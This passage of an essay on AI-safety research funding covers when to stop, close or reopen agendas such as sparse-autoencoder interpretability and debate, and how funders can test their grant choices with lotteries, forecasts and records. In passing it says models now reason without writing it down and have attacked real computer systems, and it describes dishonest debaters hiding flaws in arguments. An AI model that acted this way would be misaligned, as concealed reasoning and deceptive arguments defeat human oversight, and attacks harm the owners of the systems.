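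Skeptics responded quickly. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) gives the views of Chris Potts of Stanford, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons, but more neurons overall, for each word or word fragment. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000, which is a lot to read even if each neuron is clear on its own.

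Funders had some warning of the revival. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had shown that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. By December 2026 the evidence justified paying for replications and for comparisons with simple probes, but not yet a return to 2024 levels of spending, because a sparse description of a model isn't necessarily useful.

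Meanwhile the other leading team, at Anthropic, moved away from the ambitious goal of full reverse-engineering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on December 3 that the team was concentrating on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It changed course mostly because near-term work had become more urgent. Models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and have attacked real computer systems, so investigators need tools today. Full reverse-engineering may have become more feasible during the same months. A private funder doesn't face the same pressure, so it could reasonably back the long-term work that both companies have reduced.

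This history also shows why it matters how broadly a fund defines an arm. A fund that had treated all interpretability as one arm and dropped it in March 2025 would have cut off the neuron research too, while a fund that dropped only SAEs could still have supported it.

### MIRI's private research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, began a new research push in 2017. In 2018 it announced it would keep most results private by default, partly to avoid helping anyone build dangerous AI. In April 2020 Open Philanthropy gave it $7.7 million over two years, the largest grant MIRI had received. That December MIRI reported limited progress, and its research leaders no longer had enough hope in the work to keep it as their main effort. In 2024 MIRI turned mainly to public communication and policy.

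MIRI deserves credit for deciding on its own to stop and for saying so. But its funders couldn't use the quiet-years calculation, because outsiders hear nothing about private research whether it is going well or badly. A fund that supports secret work should have someone it trusts read the results in confidence every year. The secrecy also limited what others could learn from the failure, since they couldn't see which ideas MIRI had tried or why each failed.

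### How debate regained support

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, then at OpenAI, and two colleagues proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate a question before a human judge. They hoped people could judge an argument about something too difficult to work out alone. Researchers at OpenAI described a serious obstacle in 2020. A dishonest debater could build a long argument containing a flaw that neither side could find. In a 2022 experiment at New York University, reading arguments for competing answers didn't help people answer hard comprehension questions.

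A funder might well have dropped debate at that point. But people had written the arguments in that experiment, because language models weren't yet good enough to do it. In 2024 Khan and colleagues had language models debate similar questions, and human judges who couldn't read the passage chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without arguments. The two experiments differed in other ways, so better debaters may not explain the whole change. Irving had meanwhile moved to the UK AI Security Institute, where a team worked on the theory and in 2025 published a new form of debate designed to address the hidden-flaw problem.

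Debate came back because the tools had improved and a few people had kept working on the theory. If a funder had closed the agenda in 2022 with a note to repeat the experiment once models could write the arguments, they would have known when to look again.

### Whether to reward ambitious work that fails

Braun's May 2026 thread was mainly about whether people who try ambitious ideas and fail should get credit. Braun wanted to celebrate them even when many others could have seen at the time that the work would lead nowhere, unless it was likely to do harm. Such researchers give up money and status, and nobody else thanks them.

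Shlegeris would have limited the praise to directions that were worth trying given what people knew when they started. He included the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work but not ambitious interpretability. He also thought ambition had made the interpretability research worse, and wished researchers had adopted the pragmatic approach earlier or described their progress more carefully.

The SAE history supports Shlegeris on the second point, since Google DeepMind's team thinks it would have learned much faster with practical tests. The return to neurons complicates the first. If Cammarata is right, understanding whole networks was a reasonable goal, and the field lost years because of one mistaken assumption about how to pursue it.

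Shlegeris also doubted that funding pulls people toward immediate problems, though he accepted that jobs at AI companies do. Max Nadeau, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the previous year for people using mathematical methods to get stronger guarantees of safety. That is about a ninth of what Coefficient committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. Nadeau didn't claim that it was enough. Braun replied that the harder problem is evaluating proposals that have no short-term milestones and often come from people without an obvious track record.

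Another commenter, yams, guessed that only a few dozen people can seriously evaluate such proposals, and that most of them prefer their own directions. Other researchers questioned whether ambition is a good target. Adam Shai pointed out that the people with the most ambitious programs tend to have the least experience, and thought it fair for funders to hold them to a higher bar. Richard Ngo argued that trying to be ambitious closes people off from interesting questions that they don't yet know how to scale up.

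When an agenda fails, a funder can reread what it wrote when it made the grant and judge whether the bet was good on the evidence available then. It can also check whether the team reported the failure clearly enough for others to use. A team that did well on both should be a strong candidate for money to try something else. Renewing the failed agenda would instead reward persistence, and praising every failure equally would give careful teams no advantage over careless ones.

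### Stopping too soon and stopping too late

The earlier example can show the loss from each mistake. The table gives the average gain, compared with spending everything on the established agenda, from funding each agenda for a fixed number of years unless a breakthrough comes first.

| Maximum years funded | Slow agenda | Fast agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.60 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 3.22 |
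| 3 | 0.68 | 3.05 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 2.56 |
| 6 | −0.25 | 1.28 |

Stopping a year too early or too late matters fairly little, so a funder needn't agonize over a close decision. Never trying the agenda or never stopping leads to larger losses. For the slow agenda, six years of funding without a breakthrough cost more than the chance of one was worth.

Funders who drop an agenda too late can see their mistake, because they paid for work that produced no results. If they drop it too soon, nobody finds out what another year of work would have produced unless another funder pays for it. A fund that learns only from the mistakes it can see will therefore become quicker to drop agendas over time, whether or not it should.

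The harm from stopping too soon also depends on who else is funding the agenda. If a fund with 0.5% of the field's money leaves, a promising team can look for funding elsewhere, but if Coefficient leaves, the agenda may end. It may also end if its funders all leave in response to the same discouraging paper, which is a reason for at least one of them to keep funding a small team.

### Closing an agenda so that someone can reopen it

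Suppose that rebuilding a team after closing the slow agenda would cost as much as half a unit of progress. The fund should still stop when the chance that the idea is sound falls below 20%. But it should reopen the agenda only when the chance rises above about 28%, because the expected gain must then also cover the cost of rebuilding. Between those two figures, it should leave the agenda as it is, whether running or closed. Without this gap, the fund could repeatedly dismiss and rehire the same people as new papers slightly changed its estimate.

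An exit grant makes it cheaper to rebuild an agenda later. For a team that costs $50,000 a month, three months of salaries and another $50,000 for documentation come to $200,000. The grant should pay for a usable record of the code, the data, the failed experiments and what the team would try next. It also gives the researchers time to find other work in the field. Google DeepMind's team found that its members' skills carried over well to other safety problems, so a fund can often drop an agenda and keep supporting its researchers.

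Before the team disperses, the fund should write down what would make it reconsider. Useful conditions describe something that an outsider could check:

- For SAEs, a new design beats a linear probe on jailbreaks that neither has seen, in a comparison that an independent group runs.
- For a theoretical agenda, someone proves the simple case that defeated the original team, or shows that its counterexample depends on an unrealistic assumption.
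- For an agenda that failed because models were too weak, a new model passes a test of the missing ability.

Conditions of the third kind need a date, because AI models change so quickly that a failure can be out of date within a year. The kind of progress that led ARIA to cancel its machine-learning competition can also make an abandoned idea workable. The fund should name one person to check the conditions every six months. If the team left working code, AI agents could rerun the old experiment on each new generation of models for far less than the original cost, and that person would only have to read the result.

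## Testing whether the allocation method works

A fund could close its weak agendas carefully, reopen the right ones, and still be bad at choosing proposals. To find out whether it chooses well, it has to compare its method with another. Most funds can't, because they use one method at a time and track only the projects they fund.

### A trial among borderline proposals

A partial lottery makes a fair comparison possible, because chance alone decides which borderline proposals get money. Suppose a committee normally settles a fund's close calls, and the fund wants to know whether the committee does better than a draw. It could run this test:

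1. Reviewers score the proposals and identify the close calls as usual.
2. The committee lists the close calls it would fund, and a colleague keeps the list sealed.
3. The fund ignores the list and draws the winners at random.
4. Two years later, assessors who don't know who won judge what every team has done, including the losers.

Some winners will be on the committee's list and others won't. If the listed winners do better than the others, the committee's judgment was probably worth having. If they do no better, the fund could have skipped the committee's discussion.

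Tracking the rejected teams shows how teams do without the grant. A committee can seem to choose well by picking teams that would have succeeded anyway. If its favorites do equally well whether they win or lose, the grants added nothing. In alignment, many rejected teams will find money elsewhere, and assessors need to record this or they will underestimate how much the grants helped.

### How many projects a trial needs

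For a 90% chance of detecting a real difference between two methods, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs:

funded projects per method = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / d², or about 21 / d²

Here d is the difference between the two groups' average results, in standard deviations.

In *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (2023), Stafford, Rombach and colleagues worked through such a trial for a British health research program. They set d at 0.4, which requires 132 funded projects per method, or 1,320 applications in total if 20% succeed. They assumed a large funder could enter 180 borderline applications a year, so recruitment alone would take 7.3 years. Allowing time for the research to reach patients, they expected final results around year 17. The trial itself might cost only about £1 million, since the funder would have awarded the grants anyway.

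A difference of 0.4 is also optimistic. Detecting a difference of 0.2, roughly that between a 30% and a 40% success rate, takes about 1,050 funded projects. The table shows what differences alignment funders could detect if they split all their grants evenly between two methods.

| Source of projects | Funded projects | Smallest difference the trial would probably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Example fund, one round | 16 | 1.62 |
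| UK Alignment Project, first round | 60 | 0.84 |
| Example fund, four rounds | 64 | 0.81 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | 0.36 |

With a difference of 0.84 standard deviations, the average project under the better method would beat about 80% of projects under the other. Changing how a panel settles close calls could not plausibly produce a difference that large.

The Long-Term Future Fund comes closest to being able to run a usable trial. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that it paid out 327 grants in 16 months and accepted 37.4% of applications. At that rate, if only a third of its grants were close calls, matching the 264 projects in Stafford and colleagues' trial would have taken more than three years. Many of the grants also paid for things other than research.

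A funder's sample size depends on what it measures. Stafford and colleagues give the example of a call with 100 applications, three investigators on each, four reviews of each and a 10% success rate. This call provides 300 people to survey and 400 reviews to analyze, but only ten funded projects. One call may therefore be enough to show whether a lottery changes applicants' attitudes or saves reviewers time, while comparing research results takes many calls. This partly explains why funders have learned more from existing lotteries about applicants than about research results.

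A fund can shrink the trial by randomizing only where the methods disagree. Suppose each method would fund 60 proposals, and they agree on 45. The fund pays for those 45, then picks the other 15 at random from the 30 proposals that only one method chose. A difference of 0.2 across the whole portfolio is a difference of 0.8 among the contested projects, so the trial needs four or five rounds instead of 17 or 18. But the fund has to apply both methods to every proposal.

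Stafford and colleagues also recommend that funders run trials together. Merle Jacob of Lund University, who reviewed their paper, objected that joint funding is rare and that funders' differing legal powers complicate it. Private alignment funders have fewer such obstacles, and several already judge the same applicants through shared platforms.

### Comparing proposals on either side of the funding line

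Without a lottery, a fund can compare teams just above its funding line with teams just below, as Howell did for the energy awards. The comparison works only if the fund follows its own scores, because a grantmaker who lifts favorites over the line makes the two groups differ in more than funding. It measures what the money did for teams near the line but gives little evidence of whether the ranking was right. If a round has only five teams close to the line on each side, the comparison can reliably detect only differences of about two standard deviations or more.

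### Replaying old decisions

In a replay, a researcher applies a new rule to old proposals and looks up how the rule's choices turned out. Rejected proposals usually have no results, so Wang used conference papers instead, and Zhuo estimated the missing results with a model. Wang could find only small public sets of reviewers' scores for unfunded grant applications, and none included later outcomes. FAS's *Unlocking Federal Grant Data To Inform Evidence-Based Science Funding* urges the NIH and the NSF to give researchers structured access to their past scores and decisions. That would help, but most rejected projects would still have no outcomes.

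A fund that makes some decisions at random can later estimate how a different selection rule would have done. Suppose it drew ten winners from a band of 20 proposals and wants to evaluate a rule favoring first-time applicants. The rule would have chosen ten of the 20, and the draw will have funded about five of those. Their average result is an unbiased but noisy estimate for all ten. If a committee had chosen the winners, the fund would have results only for proposals that the committee also liked, which could bias the estimate.

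### Simulating a lottery alongside the panel

Stafford and colleagues describe a shadow experiment, in which the funder decides as usual and a computer works out what a lottery would have done with the same proposals. Suppose 40 proposals are fundable, ten of them from first-time applicants, and the panel funds ten. A lottery would fund 2.5 first-timers on average, and would fund none only about 4% of the time. If the panel funds no first-timers, it is probably favoring people it knows.

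A shadow experiment costs almost nothing, but it can't show whether favoring familiar people was a mistake. Simulations meant to answer that question, such as Avin's, depend on assumptions about how good the unfamiliar projects are.

### Scoring reviewers' forecasts

A fund can also ask reviewers for the probability that each project will reach a stated result by a stated date, then compare the forecasts with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the project reached the result by that date and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A reviewer who says 70% scores 0.09 if the project succeeds and 0.49 if it fails.

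The score needs a benchmark. If 35% of projects succeed, a reviewer who always forecasts 35% will average about 0.23. A skilled reviewer who can sort the projects into a half with a 50% chance of success and a half with a 20% chance will average about 0.21. That skill would be very useful to a fund, but scores depend so much on luck that the fund would need about 380 forecasts to have a 90% chance of detecting it.

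Asking several questions about each grant would produce forecasts faster, although answers about the same project tend to be correlated. Lightcone Commons encourages funders to defer to evaluators with strong track records, and scored forecasts are one of the few ways to identify them.

### What alignment funders have checked

The most detailed outside review is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021). At least two years after the fund made its November 2018 and April 2019 grants, Sempere searched the web for signs of their results and rated each grant against what the fund seemed to expect.

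| Sempere's rating | Grants | Money, to the nearest $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 | $179,000 |
| Met expectations | 5 | $147,000 |
| Fell short of expectations | 3 | $80,000 |
| Failed | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information to judge | 6 | $288,000 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40%, found that disappointing at first, and then suggested it might be about right for a fund that takes risks. If all six grants with unknown outcomes succeeded, the share would be 74%. Some may have, since Sempere learned from follow-up inquiries that some grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

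Sempere left out five grants because of a possible conflict of interest, and not all of the 23 paid for research. One of the successes was $39,000 for Robert Miles's videos about alignment, whose average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere noted that the value of those views depends on whether they lead to more researchers, donors or wider changes in society, which is hard to measure.

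The review can't show whether the fund chose well, because nobody tracked the applicants it rejected. The review did find that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed were much more likely to succeed. A fund could raise its success rate by backing only such people, but it would then explore less.

Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor any large donor had already done such a review. EA Funds, which ran the fund, says the fund made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million before closing, so Sempere's review covered less than 3% of them. No comparable review of the others seems to exist.

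Donors have complained about this. In July 2022 EA Funds approved $100,000 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, *Review of past grants* found no sign of the game. The grant's main evaluator replied that it had been a bad grant in retrospect, but that most early projects of this kind produce nothing. A fund manager said that grantees send progress reports every six months, and that agreeing on concrete conditions for payment could double the time needed to evaluate an application. Another person from the fund wanted more time for public retrospectives.

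Commenters suggested an automatic form on which grantees would see their original goals and report how they had done, with random audits to encourage honest answers. Another commenter proposed spending 2% of the money on an outside evaluator.

The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has promised quarterly reports that include an impact assessment, and EA Funds expects to publish the first before the end of 2026. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving wrote in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that the organization's strategy for technical AI safety was underdeveloped, probably for lack of staff and expertise.

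### Government metascience offices

Metascience is the study of how science works, including how funders choose what to support. In September 2026 the NSF announced an Office of Metascience, which is part of the director's office and has promised to publish its experiments and findings. *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026), by the NSF's acting director, set out plans to try golden tickets, distributed review (in which applicants typically review one another's proposals), awards of five years or longer, and payments tied to milestones. A month earlier the NSF had released more than $1.5 billion in funding calls, many of which it designed to allow structured experiments on award length, review method and decision speed.

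The NSF handles far more proposals than any alignment funder, so it could run trials that those funders can't, though it may not run them well. Zhang (2026), in *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan*, reported that outside researchers feared political interference in grants. Mary Feeney, a former NSF program director, said that a metascience office has to be "independent and trusted". Faherty (2026), in *New Science’s Report on the NSF*, raises the more basic problem that science has no widely accepted, rigorous measure of research quality. An alignment fund has the same problem, which a lottery trial won't solve.

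Britain's Metascience Unit has been running for longer. One of its pilots sped up grant decisions by three months, according to *Science agencies need metascience units*, an article from the American think tank IFP. Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age* reports that the unit also found that the consistency of reviewers' scores rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. Stafford and colleagues' arithmetic favors quick measurements like these. In October the NSF and the unit's partner, UK Research and Innovation, agreed to work together on metascience and to support an international network of such units, which could run coordinated experiments. Results about reviewers should carry over to alignment funding fairly well, but results about which projects succeed may not, because success in most sciences doesn't mean making AI safer.

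### A minimum record

A fund that can't run a trial can still keep the data a trial would need. The data should cover every proposal, including those the fund rejects.

| When | What to record | What the fund can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| On arrival | Agenda, amount requested, any earlier grants | Run shadow experiments |
| Before discussion | Each reviewer's score and one or two dated forecasts | Score forecasts, and see whether discussion improved the choice |
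| At the decision | The result, who or what rule decided it, and the odds in any draw | Replay the decision under another rule |
| Eighteen months later | Whether the forecast results happened, and any other funding | Compare accepted teams with rejected ones |

The example fund receives 80 proposals a round, so spending half an hour on each would take 40 hours. An outside assessor could check ten randomly chosen cases in another 30 hours. At $100 an hour, the whole record would cost about $7,000, or 0.07% of the round.

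The fund should choose the follow-up date and the questions before it knows any results, so that nobody can pick a measure because it makes the method look good. It can keep the individual entries private. Sempere withheld most of the assessments of named grantees, because a mistaken or harsh one could hurt somebody who had taken a reasonable risk. Funds that use the same form could pool their totals without publishing names.
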